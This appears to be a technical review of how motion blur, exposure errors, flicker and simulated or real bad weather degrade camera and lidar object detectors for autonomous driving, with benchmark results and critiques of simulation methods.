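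The usual solution is to take several exposures and combine them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) frame, using the short exposure for the bright areas and the long one for the dark areas. Objects that move between exposures appear in two places, an error known as ghosting. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Contreras, Monroy and Bacca, 2025) assumes three exposures of 33 ms each. At that interval, the pedestrian 15 m away shifts by 4 pixels between exposures, and in the turning car the whole scene shifts by about 21 pixels. Sensors that take the exposures in quicker succession reduce the shift but do not eliminate it.

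The way the camera merges the exposures can cause further losses. Onzon, Bömer and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, point out that manufacturers typically tune the merging for people looking at a display, not for a detector. The stereo camera in *Robust and Accurate Object Velocity Detection by Stereo Camera for Autonomous Driving* (2020) does not merge the pictures. It uses a long exposure to find objects and lanes and a short one to find lights and traffic signs. Its designers estimate that night detection requires a thousandfold range, and that compressing this range into one picture loses too much information for accurate recognition.

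### Rolling shutters and flickering lights

Most camera sensors expose and read a frame row by row. If the last row starts 20 ms after the first, a turn at 30 degrees per second shifts the bottom of the picture by 12.6 pixels relative to the top, which makes vertical posts appear to lean. A pedestrian who fills an eighth of the frame's height appears to lean by less than 2 pixels, which is unlikely to prevent detection. The distortion matters more to software that matches camera pixels with lidar points.

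Many LED traffic lights, brake lights and electronic signs switch on and off too quickly for people to notice. Suppose a lamp is on for 2 ms in every 10. A 1 ms exposure misses the pulse entirely in 70 percent of frames, so the lamp looks dark. A 10 ms exposure always catches a full pulse's worth of light, but in sunshine it would overexpose the rest of the scene. Flicker is therefore worst in bright daylight, when exposures are shortest.

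Flashes slow enough for people to see can also disturb a detector. *PaniCar* (2025) mounted emergency lights on a parked car, filmed it from 3 to 30 m away, and found that the lights' effect on a detector's confidence in the car depended on the distance.

### Why the detector suffers

Detectors rely on edges and texture, and blur removes both along the direction of motion. At 60 m, a pedestrian's 15 cm wide leg covers 3 pixels. A blur streak of 12.6 pixels leaves only 24 percent of the leg's contrast at any point, compared with 79 percent for the 10-pixel-wide torso. The person becomes a faint vertical smudge without legs. In the same frame, a pedestrian at 15 m, with legs 12 pixels wide, remains recognisable.

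Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, point out that blur also makes the correct box ambiguous. In the turning car, the pedestrian at 60 m occupies a strip 22.6 pixels wide instead of 10. If the detector draws its box around the whole strip but the label marks the sharp outline, the intersection over union is 10/22.6, or 0.44. Under the usual threshold of 0.5, the benchmark counts the pedestrian as missed. For the pedestrian at 15 m, the intersection over union is 0.76, so the box counts as correct.

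Software can sometimes reverse part of the blur, because the light from the object is still in the picture, spread over neighbouring pixels. But the results are erratic. When Sayed and Brostow ran a deblurring model before the detector, accuracy rose from 24.4 to 31.8 on one set of blurred images, barely changed on another, and fell from 19.6 to 2.2 on a third. The deblurring was also slow, by a factor of twelve.

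Clipping leaves even less information in the image, whether glare or a long exposure causes it. Software can fill the clipped area with a plausible pedestrian or empty road, but the clipped pixels contain no evidence for either. Underexposure is sometimes easier to correct, because a weak signal may survive in the noise and software can average it over several frames.

### Measured losses from blur

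Sayed and Brostow took a standard detector trained mostly on sharp photographs and tested it on sharp and blurred versions of the same scenes. The blurred images in the RealBlur dataset come from cameras with linked shutters, while those in GoPro and REDS are only partly real. Dong, Kang and colleagues studied driving scenes in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. They added artificial motion blur at five levels to camera images from the nuScenes dataset and averaged the results. Their detectors locate objects in three dimensions, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

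| Study | Images | Detector | mAP, sharp | mAP, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayed and Brostow | GoPro | Faster R-CNN | 35.9 | 19.6 |
| Sayed and Brostow | RealBlur | Faster R-CNN | 42.4 | 29.0 |
| Sayed and Brostow | REDS | Faster R-CNN | 42.0 | 24.4 |
| Dong and colleagues | nuScenes | BEVFormer (cameras only) | 41.7 | 19.8 |
| Dong and colleagues | nuScenes | DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.7 | 11.1 |
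| Dong and colleagues | nuScenes | BEVFusion (cameras and lidar) | 68.5 | 64.7 |

Blur reduced the camera-only detectors' accuracy by between about a third and two thirds. BEVFusion's accuracy fell by only 5 percent, but its lidar data stayed clean in this test, as it would not in heavy spray. Sayed and Brostow had no human labels for their blurred images, so they used a stronger detector's output on the sharp versions as the correct answer. Their scores therefore measure agreement with that detector, including its mistakes.

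### Measured losses from wrong exposure

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) ran the cleanest test of exposure in *SNAP*. They put everyday objects such as cups, backpacks and laptops on a table in a blacked-out room and photographed 100 scenes from a tripod with over 700 combinations of camera settings. Because nothing moved, even a 30-second exposure caused no motion blur. They measured exposure in stops from the best setting, with each stop doubling or halving the light.

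All 16 detectors performed worse as exposure moved towards either extreme, and overexposure hurt them more than underexposure. Their performance began to decline within two stops of the best exposure, where image classifiers still performed at their peak. Most of the increase in error came from missed objects. Bounding-box positions were less affected, and false alarms stayed fairly low.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos trace part of the problem to training data. They examined the camera settings recorded in 13 widely used image collections and found that 50 to 80 percent of the pictures were taken in automatic mode, so most are probably well exposed. A badly exposed frame would then differ from most training images (a distribution shift), even if the scene is ordinary.

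In the same study, 43 people saw some of the photographs for a fifth of a second each and were asked to name or count the objects. On overexposed pictures, people outperformed nearly all the vision-language models (systems that answer questions about images) given the same test. On pictures more than three stops too dark, people did no better than chance. The comparison did not include the object detectors.

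Contreras and colleagues tested overexposure on road scenes by multiplying the brightness of 100 images from the KITTI driving dataset and clipping the result. Their largest detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 62.3 on the original images to 44.9 at 1.5 times the brightness and 27.1 at four times. A mid-sized version of the same detector fell only from 45.9 to 40.5, so the loss depends heavily on the model. The procedure also brightens pixels that do not clip, so clipping may not account for the whole loss.

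Real driving images with these faults are scarce. In *Edge-Assisted Object Perception for Autonomous Vehicles under Challenging Exposure and Blur Conditions*, Wang, Yao and Shi collected 10,000 frames from a test car and selected 800 with moderate to severe blur or bad exposure. They trained a small detector on 640 of them and tested it on the other 160. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, 89.5 percent of its boxes were correct, but it found only 62.5 percent of the cars and 28.2 percent of the trucks. Their redesigned detector, YOLO-EXB, had almost the same overall recall. The study had no matching set of clean images, so it is unclear how many of the missed vehicles the detector would have missed without blur or bad exposure.

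## How are bad weather and camera faults simulated?

Measuring how much fog worsens a detector's performance would ideally involve photographing the same street in clear air and in fog of known thickness, with every car and pedestrian in the same place. Nobody can arrange this on a public road. Bad weather is also rare in most recordings and hard to label, because fog hides objects from the people labelling them too. For a test on real foggy road scenes, Sakaridis and colleagues gathered 101 pictures, about half of them from the web, and labelled only 33 in fine detail.

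Rain has the same problem. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) point out that testing a detector in rain falling at 100 mm per hour would require a labelled dataset recorded entirely at that rate, and none exists. The nuScenes driving dataset marks scenes as rainy but gives no rain rate. Its rain labels were also unreliable, so the researchers checked them against historical weather records for the same place and time.

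Researchers can use simulation to add weather of any strength to a clear recording or an invented scene. The labels from the clear version usually still apply.

### Image operators

An image operator is a short function that changes the pixels of a finished photograph. Most tests that use image operators follow the format of ImageNet-C, a dataset built from a large collection of everyday photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the dataset. It has 15 corruptions (artificial degradations of clean data), each with five levels of severity, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital faults.

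They define the corruption robustness of a classifier f as

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

which is the probability that f gives the right answer y for an image x after corruption c, averaged over corruptions according to how often they occur in the real world. The benchmark itself gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so JPEG compression counts as much as fog.

YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, includes an adapted copy of the code. The table lists some of that copy's settings for all but very small images. The values in the fog row are calculated from the code for a photograph whose brightest pixel is white.

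| Operator | What the setting controls | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Spread of the noise, as a share of full brightness | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | Photons counted in a white pixel | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| Motion blur | Spread of the streak, in pixels | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Zoom blur | Largest enlargement | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Fog | Share of contrast that survives | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
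| Brightness | Amount added, as a share of full brightness | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | Share of contrast that survives | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

These operators are fast, need only the photograph and let every laboratory run the same test, but they model less physics than one would expect from their names. At severity 3, the brightness operator adds about 77 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so a coat at 40 and asphalt at 90 become 117 and 167. A camera that doubled its exposure time would record 80 and 180. The longer exposure doubles the difference between coat and asphalt, while the operator leaves it at 50 levels, so the operator resembles stray light in the lens more than overexposure.

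The blur operators have similar limits. Motion blur smears the whole picture by the same amount in the same direction. This imitates the blur from a turning car fairly well, but not the blur of a pedestrian moving against a still background. Zoom blur averages a series of enlarged copies, so the edges smear more than the centre, as they do when a car drives straight ahead. During a 20 ms exposure, a car at 90 km/h covers half a metre, which makes an object 5.5 m away grow by 10 percent in the image and an object 50 m away by only 1 percent. The mildest zoom blur therefore blurs the entire scene as if everything in it were about 5.5 m away.

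The snow operator works without distance information. It scatters random specks, enlarges them, smears them into streaks and lays them over a whitened copy of the photograph, so the flakes cover near and far pedestrians equally. In real snowfall, a pedestrian 5 m away hides the flakes behind them, and distant flakes merge into a veil.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the 15 operators to images of any size and applied them to street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They intended the result, Cityscapes-C, to test detectors on corruptions they had not seen before, so developers should not train on the 15 corruptions but can use four additional ones to tune their models. Good results would suggest that a detector copes with degradation in general, including kinds the benchmark does not simulate.

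Tests for cars with several sensors need to corrupt the data from each one. If a test adds fog to the images but leaves the lidar data clean, a detector that combines both can rely on the lidar more than it could in real fog. Dong and colleagues defined 27 corruptions for lidar and camera data, and their test sets are KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), they corrupted only the validation data, not the training data. Researchers still use these sets, for instance in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that applies weather and other corruptions to the camera and lidar data of nuScenes at several severities.

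In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) raise the strength of an effect step by step until the detector's output for an image first differs from its output for the clean version. This shows where the detector stops working more precisely than five severity levels can. They use seven effects from the Automold image library (fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening).

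The aim is to find the limits within which a car can operate safely, but the strength of each simulated effect is a percentage of the operator's maximum. If a detector fails at 60 percent fog, a developer cannot convert that figure into a visibility in metres for an operational design domain. It is also unclear whether a detector that fails at one strength fails at every greater strength. If it doesn't, the first failure does not separate the strengths it can handle from those it can't.

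### Fog that thickens with distance

Physics-based rendering starts from the same clear photograph but also uses the distance to the object shown in each pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues created Foggy Cityscapes this way. A pair of cameras took the original pictures, and comparing the left and right views gives a distance for most pixels, though with many gaps and errors.

The program first discards distances where the colours in the two views don't match. It then divides the picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fits a flat surface to the reliable distances in each. If a patch has too few reliable distances, the program uses the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour. From the completed distances, it calculates how much of each pixel's light would get through the fog, using the exponential formula, and smooths the result without blurring the outlines of objects.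 Finally, it estimates the fog's brightness from the sky and blends it into the picture.

Foggy Cityscapes comes in five versions, with fog thickness defined by visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m.

Suppose four pedestrians in dark coats stand 10, 25, 50 and 100 m from the camera, and each coat differs from the asphalt by 50 levels in clear air. The table shows how much of that difference remains in rendered fog with a visibility of 100 m and in ImageNet-C fog at severity 3. It leaves out the small variations that ImageNet-C's random cloud pattern adds.

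| Distance | Clear air | Rendered from depth | Image operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 50 | 37 | 14 |
| 25 m | 50 | 24 | 14 |
| 50 m | 50 | 11 | 14 |
| 100 m | 50 | 2.5 | 14 |

The operator and the rendered fog agree only at about 42 m. Compared with the rendered fog, the operator nearly erases the pedestrian just ahead of the car but leaves the most distant one far too visible. Changing the severity changes the distance at which they agree but cannot make the columns match. A detector could get a similar average score in both tests while missing different people in each.

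In the code, severities 3 and 4 remove the same amount of contrast and differ only in the texture of the cloud. The operator also darkens the photograph wherever the cloud is thin, because it scales down the pixel values after adding the cloud. At severity 3, asphalt with a pixel value of 90 can drop to about 26, whereas real daytime fog makes dark surfaces lighter.

Rendered fog looks wrong on most Cityscapes pictures because they were taken in sunny weather and have hard shadows. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only pictures with an overcast sky in which the program had also taken the fog's brightness from a true sky pixel. This left 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled pictures. They also added fog to 20,000 roughly labelled pictures without this filter, accepting less realism to get more pictures. Errors in distance also make the fog less accurate. For example, if the program assigns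 a pedestrian's patch to the surface of the wall behind them, it gives the pedestrian as much fog as the wall.

Computer-generated scenes avoid the distance errors because the position of every object is known. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) added fog to 25,000 such scenes.

In the thickest fog, labels copied from the clear picture can mark pedestrians who are no longer visible. At a visibility of 50 m, the coat 100 m away differs from the asphalt by about 0.1 levels, and this difference disappears when the software rounds each pixel to a whole number. Counting the pedestrian as a missed detection is reasonable in a safety test, since the person would still be on the road. But no improvement to the detector could prevent the miss, and training on such images teaches the model to report pedestrians for whom there is no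 evidence.

### Rendered rain

Tremblay and colleagues render rain at rates from 5 to 200 mm per hour, in two layers. The first is a veil for the distant drops, which are too small to fill a pixel. It lets through a share

exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

of the light, where R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour and d the distance in kilometres. Even at 200 mm per hour, this is equivalent to fog with a visibility of about 280 m.

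The second layer contains the streaks. In rain of 50 mm per hour, only about 1 percent of the drops are close and large enough to cover a pixel. A particle simulator uses the car's speed and the camera's exposure time to calculate how these drops move relative to the car. For each drop, the program picks a matching streak from a database of computer-rendered ones and warps it to fit the drop's path. It then colours the streak with the light the drop would gather from its surroundings and blurs it if the drop is out of focus. Finally, it restores the picture's average brightness, as automatic exposure would.

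The renderer mainly adds falling rain. It leaves the road dry and adds no puddles, reflections, dark clouds or water on the lens. Tremblay and colleagues found that the real rainy images from nuScenes show gloomy scenes with a heavily overcast sky and out-of-focus drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain. A detector that passes the rendered test has shown that it can cope with streaks and a thin veil, which is useful but covers only part of driving in rain.

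### Rendered fog and snow for lidar

A lidar recording contains distances, so a program can apply the weather to each point separately. The fog simulation by Hahner and colleagues compares each point's weakened echo with the echo from the fog. If the fog's echo is stronger, the simulation moves the point to the distance where that echo peaks. It also shifts these false points by small random amounts, since otherwise they would form a perfect circle around the car.

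The method reproduces a pattern from real recordings, in which false points fill the open side of a road but not the side with a hill. It approximates the lidar's optics, because manufacturers generally do not publish the details, and it assumes the fog is uniform.

Visibility alone may not describe fog well enough for lidar simulation. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculated the fog's echo from droplet sizes instead of using the usual estimate from visibility. The droplet-based method produced more points in the simulated recordings, and the visibility-based method somewhat overstated detection performance. The two methods gave comparable results in moderate fog, so droplet size matters most when the fog is dense.

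Snow needs a different method because flakes are large and far apart, so a beam either hits one or misses it. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) models flakes as opaque spheres scattered at random around the sensor, with numbers and sizes that depend on the snowfall rate. For each beam, the program calculates which flakes are in its path and what share of the beam each one blocks. An echo's strength is proportional to that share and to the object's reflectivity, and it falls with the square of the distance. The program then adds up the echoes and records a point at the highest peak in the combined signal.

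A snowflake 5 m from a lidar might block 2 percent of a beam, while the other 98 percent reaches a car at 50 m. If both reflect equally well, the flake's echo is about twice as strong as the car's (0.02/5² versus 0.98/50²). The lidar then records the flake instead of that point on the car, even though almost all the light went past the flake. It still records the car normally from a neighbouring beam that hits no flake.

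An older method, LISA, instead weakens every point according to its distance, which makes the simulated snow resemble fog. This could mislead a developer about how to fix the problem, because software can remove isolated false points near the car much more easily than it can restore echoes that have faded everywhere.

The snow simulation also models wet roads. A thin film of water reflects the laser pulse away from the car like a mirror, so the echo from the asphalt weakens or disappears. In the real bad-weather recordings that Hahner and colleagues examined, wet roads were the main cause of missing points on the road surface.

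### Virtual worlds

A driving simulator creates the whole scene, including the streets, traffic, light and weather. CARLA, a widely used simulator built on a game engine, lets researchers set the cloud cover, rain, puddles, fog and height of the sun. Because the simulator places every object, it can label each frame exactly. It can also stage situations that would be too dangerous to film and run closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions, such as braking, change what its cameras see next.

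Sun and colleagues used CARLA to produce the SHIFT dataset, which contains 4,850 sequences with 2.5 million labelled frames, or more than 70 hours of driving. In 4,250 of the sequences, conditions stay the same throughout, and the team calls the differences between these sequences discrete shifts. In the other 600, conditions change gradually, which the team calls continuous shifts. These 600 sequences last from 20 seconds to 33 minutes, so researchers can test whether a slow change is easier to handle than a fast one.

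They argue that corruptions such as blur and added noise, however carefully designed, cannot fully represent real-world visual changes. In a simulator, wet roads reflect light and all the shadows change at dusk. But most of CARLA's weather settings are percentages of the simulator's maximum, so a developer cannot read the visibility in metres directly from a fog density of 90.

Simulations can also misrepresent how people behave in bad weather. SHIFT combines every kind of weather with every density of traffic and pedestrians equally often. This helps researchers isolate the effect of the weather, but it means that pavements are crowded as often in heavy rain as in sunshine. Real drivers slow down on wet roads, leave larger gaps and switch on their lights, and pedestrians put up umbrellas or run. Simulated drivers and pedestrians do these things only if someone has programmed them to. Adding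 weather to a clear recording creates the same problem, because the recorded drivers were on a dry road and could see well.

Simulated graphics also differ from photographs, so a detector trained on real pictures is subject to a distribution shift in the simulator even in clear weather. Sun and colleagues trained their detectors on simulated clear scenes before testing them in simulated fog and rain, so that they wouldn't confuse this shift with the effect of the weather.

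### Weather that a model has learned

Developers can train a model to turn clear pictures into rainy ones instead of programming the physics. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator alters clear pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the results from real rainy pictures. The generator improves until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them reliably.

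Since nobody has matching photographs of the same street in clear and rainy weather, Tremblay and colleagues used CycleGAN, which learns from two unpaired collections of images. They trained it on about 20,000 clear and 5,400 rainy images from nuScenes. One generator turns a clear image into a rainy one, and a second translates it back. Training penalizes any difference between the result and the original, so that the street stays recognisable.

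Sixty-seven people then rated how realistic the rain looked. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs scored 0.77, the GAN's pictures 0.68 and the physics-based pictures 0.44. But the GAN's pictures contained obvious geometric errors. In one, the wet road reflected a pole that did not exist. The GAN also blurred entire pictures, because it had not learned to separate the rainy scene from the drops on the lens in its training images. Realistic appearance is therefore a weak test of whether a simulation is suitable for measuring detection performance.

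The GAN also offers no control over the amount of rain. Tremblay and colleagues addressed this by first using the GAN to make the scene wet and gloomy, then rendering rain streaks on top at a chosen rate. People rated the combination at 0.52, so adding control made the images somewhat less realistic.

For safety tests, the worst error a generator can make is to change the objects in a picture. Suppose pedestrians appear in a third of the clear training pictures but only a tenth of the rainy ones. Removing pedestrians then makes the generator's output look more like the rainy collection, so training can reward it. Translating the output back to clear weather during training discourages this but does not rule it out. If the generator erases a pedestrian, the label copied from the clear picture still marks one, and the test wrongly counts a miss against the detector. If the generator adds a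 pedestrian, the test counts a correct detection as a false alarm.

Newer generators are often diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures step by step. To change the weather, a developer adds noise to a clear photograph and has the model remove it, guided by a description such as "heavy snow at dusk". Adding more noise allows a more thorough change of weather but destroys more of the original scene, including small objects such as distant pedestrians. Developers can limit the damage by also giving the model a depth map or the positions of the road users.

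World models extend this to video. They predict the next frames from the previous ones and the car's steering and speed, so a planner can drive inside the generated scene. The model must keep each object's shape and position consistent over many frames and generate whatever comes into view as the car moves.

It is difficult to automate checks that labels still match an image after a generator adds bad weather. If a detector misses a labelled pedestrian in generated snow, the generator may have erased the person, or the detector may have failed because of the snow, which is the failure the test is meant to measure. Human checks avoid this ambiguity but lose some of the speed that makes generated data attractive.

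### Fog and rain chambers

Nozzles fill a weather chamber with fog or rain, and physical sensors record it. Instruments measure the visibility or the rain rate, so researchers can repeat a test and compare sensors under the same conditions. Hahner and colleagues cite a comparison of several lidars in such a chamber, and an earlier fog simulation that aimed only to reproduce measurements from a chamber 30 m long.

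The chamber is too short to show how a pedestrian 100 m away would look in fog with a visibility of 100 m, because 41 percent of the contrast still remains at 30 m. Its operators could make the fog four times thicker and place the pedestrian at 25 m, which would leave the same 5 percent of contrast as at 100 m in the original fog. But the pedestrian would then be four times as tall in the image and much easier to detect.

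The end wall may also suppress false lidar points, as the hill does on a real road, so a problem that appears on an open motorway could go unnoticed in a chamber. Chambers also offer little variety of scenes, and Tremblay and colleagues mention a chamber dataset with only four scenarios. Chambers are therefore better suited to measuring a sensor and checking a simulation than to testing a detector on the range of scenes found in traffic.

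### Simulating the detector's mistakes

Developers can test how the rest of the car reacts to poor detection without simulating images. A perception error model takes the true list of objects from a simulator, deletes some objects, shifts the boxes of others and adds a few that do not exist, then passes the list to the planner. Developers first run the detector on labelled recordings and measure how often each error occurs, for example by distance, type of object and weather.

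This is much faster than rendering camera images, and it allows precise experiments. A developer can test what happens if the car detects pedestrians 20 m later than usual, without having to work out how much fog would cause such a delay.

The simplest way to simulate missed detections is to draw a random number for each object in each frame, but this can be badly misleading. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 40 percent of foggy frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and the tracker easily fills the gaps. But fog and glare persist from one frame to the next. If a miss is followed by another miss 95 percent of the time, the chance of ten in a row becomes 0.4 × 0.95⁹, or about 25 percent. Both simulations have the same average miss rate, but only the second regularly tests the planner with a pedestrian who goes undetected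 for ten frames, which is a third of a second at 30 frames per second.

Errors also occur together. A low sun can hide both a pedestrian and the car beside them at once, and an error model that treats the two separately will rarely reproduce this. The model also cannot produce a kind of mistake that never occurred in the recordings used to build it. Developers therefore still need real or simulated bad weather to build an error model, and they have to measure the errors again whenever they change the detector.

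## How much do object detectors lose, in simulated and in real bad weather?

In published tests of bad weather, detectors have lost from none to more than 90 percent of their accuracy. Part of that range reflects real differences between detectors and between conditions. The rest comes from how the tests state the loss, whether they use simulated or photographed weather, and which clear-weather pictures they use as the baseline.

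### Two ways to state a loss

Michaelis and colleagues run a detector on every combination of corruption and severity and average the scores. They call the result mean performance under corruption,

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P_{c,s},

where P_{c,s} is the score on images with corruption c at severity s, N_c is the number of corruptions and N_s the number of severity levels. With 15 corruptions and five levels, this is an average over 75 versions of the test set. Dividing by the score on clean images gives the relative performance under corruption,

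rPC = mPC / P_clean.

In their tests with synthetic fog, a detector scored 36.4 on clear street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 with fog added at visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m. The mPC for fog is the average of those last three scores, 24.7, and the rPC is 24.7/36.4, or 68 percent. The average hides how quickly accuracy falls, from 83 percent of the clear-weather score in the thinnest fog to 51 percent in the thickest.

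Other papers use the same ratio under different names. Dong and colleagues report the share lost instead of the share kept, and call it the relative corruption error. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies the ratio to real weather and calls it the Weather Robustness Index.

A detector can keep a larger share of its clear-weather accuracy than another and still be less accurate in bad weather. Mahin's team found that Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, kept 80 percent of its clear-weather accuracy on average across real fog, rain, snow and night. YOLO11m, which predicts all its boxes in a single pass, kept 75 percent. But YOLO11m still scored higher in those conditions, with 50.9 against Faster R-CNN's 45.0, because its clear-weather score was 68.2 and Faster R-CNN's was 55.9. The share kept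 is useful for comparing conditions with one detector, but the score in bad weather matters more for choosing between detectors.

### Corrupted photographs

In 2019 Michaelis and colleagues applied their 15 corruptions to two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO, and to the Cityscapes street scenes. They trained the detectors separately for each collection, on clean pictures. The table gives some of their results.

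| Pictures | Detector | Clean score | mPC | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN, smallest backbone | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN, largest backbone | 41.3 | 23.4 | 57% |
| COCO | Cascade R-CNN | 40.4 | 20.1 | 50% |
| COCO | Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% |
| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
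| Cityscapes | Mask R-CNN | 37.5 | 11.7 | 31% |

Detectors did worst on the Cityscapes street scenes, which the researchers link to the many small objects in them. COCO and Cityscapes use the same score, and the same detector design kept half of its accuracy on COCO and a third on Cityscapes. PASCAL VOC is not a fair comparison, because its score counts any box with an intersection over union of at least 0.5 as correct, while the other two average over stricter thresholds up to 0.95.

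The COCO results also suggest that the damage occurs in the detector's backbone, which turns pixels into features, more than in its head, which turns the features into boxes and classes. Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points with each of four backbones, so the better backbones kept only the lead they already had on clean images. Cascade R-CNN has a more elaborate head, which raised the clean score by four points but the corrupted score by only two. The researchers conclude that a better head cannot extract more once the backbone's features are badly impaired. Blur was the exception to the constant loss of 18 points.

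The amount a corruption changes an image's pixels is a poor guide to how much it harms detection. On PASCAL VOC, detectors tended to do slightly better under corruptions that changed the pixels more (correlation 0.45). Fog and brightening alter almost every pixel but leave edges in place, whereas impulse noise replaces only scattered pixels and does much more damage. Detectors may also handle images that look terrible to a person and struggle with images that look fine.

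### Detectors that work in three dimensions

Safe driving requires knowing where an obstacle is on the road as well as where it appears in the image. Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, using corrupted data from three datasets: 11 on KITTI, 10 on nuScenes and 3 on the Waymo Open Dataset. The table shows mAP for five of the nuScenes detectors, averaged over five severities of each kind of simulated weather.

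| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | cameras | 23.9 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| BEVFormer | cameras | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| TransFusion | both | 66.4 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |

In simulated snow, the camera-only detectors lose almost all their accuracy, while the lidar detector CenterPoint loses 6 percent. Some of this gap must come from the simulation, because a simple image operator adds snow to the camera images while a physical model adds it to the lidar data. BEVFormer scored the same with and without simulated sunlight, although a low sun that saturates part of the sensor would hide any object in that part of the image. The simulated sun probably leaves most of the visual evidence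 intact and so understates the loss.

On KITTI the lidar detectors' scores fell far more. In snow, SECOND, a lidar-only detector, fell from 81.6 to 52.3, and 3DSSD, another lidar-only detector, fell from 80.0 to 27.1. Dong and colleagues suggest that the nuScenes detectors cope better because their training data include rainy drives. The scoring may also contribute, because a slightly misplaced box can fail on KITTI but pass on nuScenes. KITTI requires a car's predicted box to overlap the true one by 70 percent in three dimensions, while nuScenes uses only the distance between their centres on the ground.

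Combining sensors makes a detector more robust as long as one of them still works. Focals Conv, which combines camera and lidar, scored 85.9 on clean KITTI data, higher than SECOND, but dropped to 34.8 when snow affected both sensors. It lost much less when noise was added only to the lidar data.

The paper's most quoted result is that motion-level corruptions do the most harm. For detectors with lidar, motion blur causes little of this harm. A lidar scan takes time, so software has to correct each point for how far the car has moved in the meantime. The most damaging of the three motion-level corruptions adds errors to this correction. It cut BEVFusion's score from 68.5 to 27.6, compared with 51.6 for objects displaced by their own movement and 64.7 for blurred images. The same errors cut CenterPoint's score from 59.3 to 11.0. Blur is a serious problem for camera-only detectors, as the earlier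 results for BEVFormer and DETR3D showed, but so is nearly every other corruption.

*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a similar benchmark for lidar. It tests eight detectors on more than 1.1 million corrupted scans, made by applying 25 corruptions at six severities to 7,481 scenes.

### Raising the strength until detection fails

In the step-by-step test by Pettersen and Zhu, each step adds 2.5 percent of an effect's maximum strength. They call the strength at which the detector's output first changes the first failure coefficient,

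FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) ≠ M(x) },

where x is the clean picture, φ(x, i) the same picture with the effect at strength i, and M the detector. Two outputs count as equal if they give the object the same class and their boxes overlap sufficiently. The measure of robustness is the average over all pictures.

The test used 100 pictures, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. Faster R-CNN kept working up to an average strength of 71.9 percent across the seven effects, compared with 43.5 percent for YOLOv11s, 43.0 percent for YOLOv5s and 39.6 percent for a model from the Detectron2 library. The table breaks down the results for the two YOLO versions.

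| Effect | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Brightening | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Darkening | 88.5% | 90.5% |

The newer version is barely more robust than the older one overall, and it is less robust in snow and shadow. With 100 pictures, differences of one or two points may well be due to chance.

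Faster R-CNN first failed at an average fog strength of 70 percent, and Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on it becomes dangerous above that strength. That average is too high for a safety limit, because the model fails on many pictures in weaker fog. The Detectron2 model's first failures in fog had a standard deviation of 25 points. If Faster R-CNN's first failures were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, it would fail on about one picture in six before fog reached 45 percent. Pettersen and Zhu say that the threshold may need to account for the standard deviation.

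Some of the numbers also reflect quirks of the image library. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors fell sharply at the first step and then rose again as the snow got heavier, which no real snowfall would cause. In rain, confidence dropped abruptly at strengths of about 40 and 60 percent. Both YOLO versions first failed in rain at about 40 percent on average, so that figure may reflect a jump in how the software simulates rain rather than a limit of the detectors.

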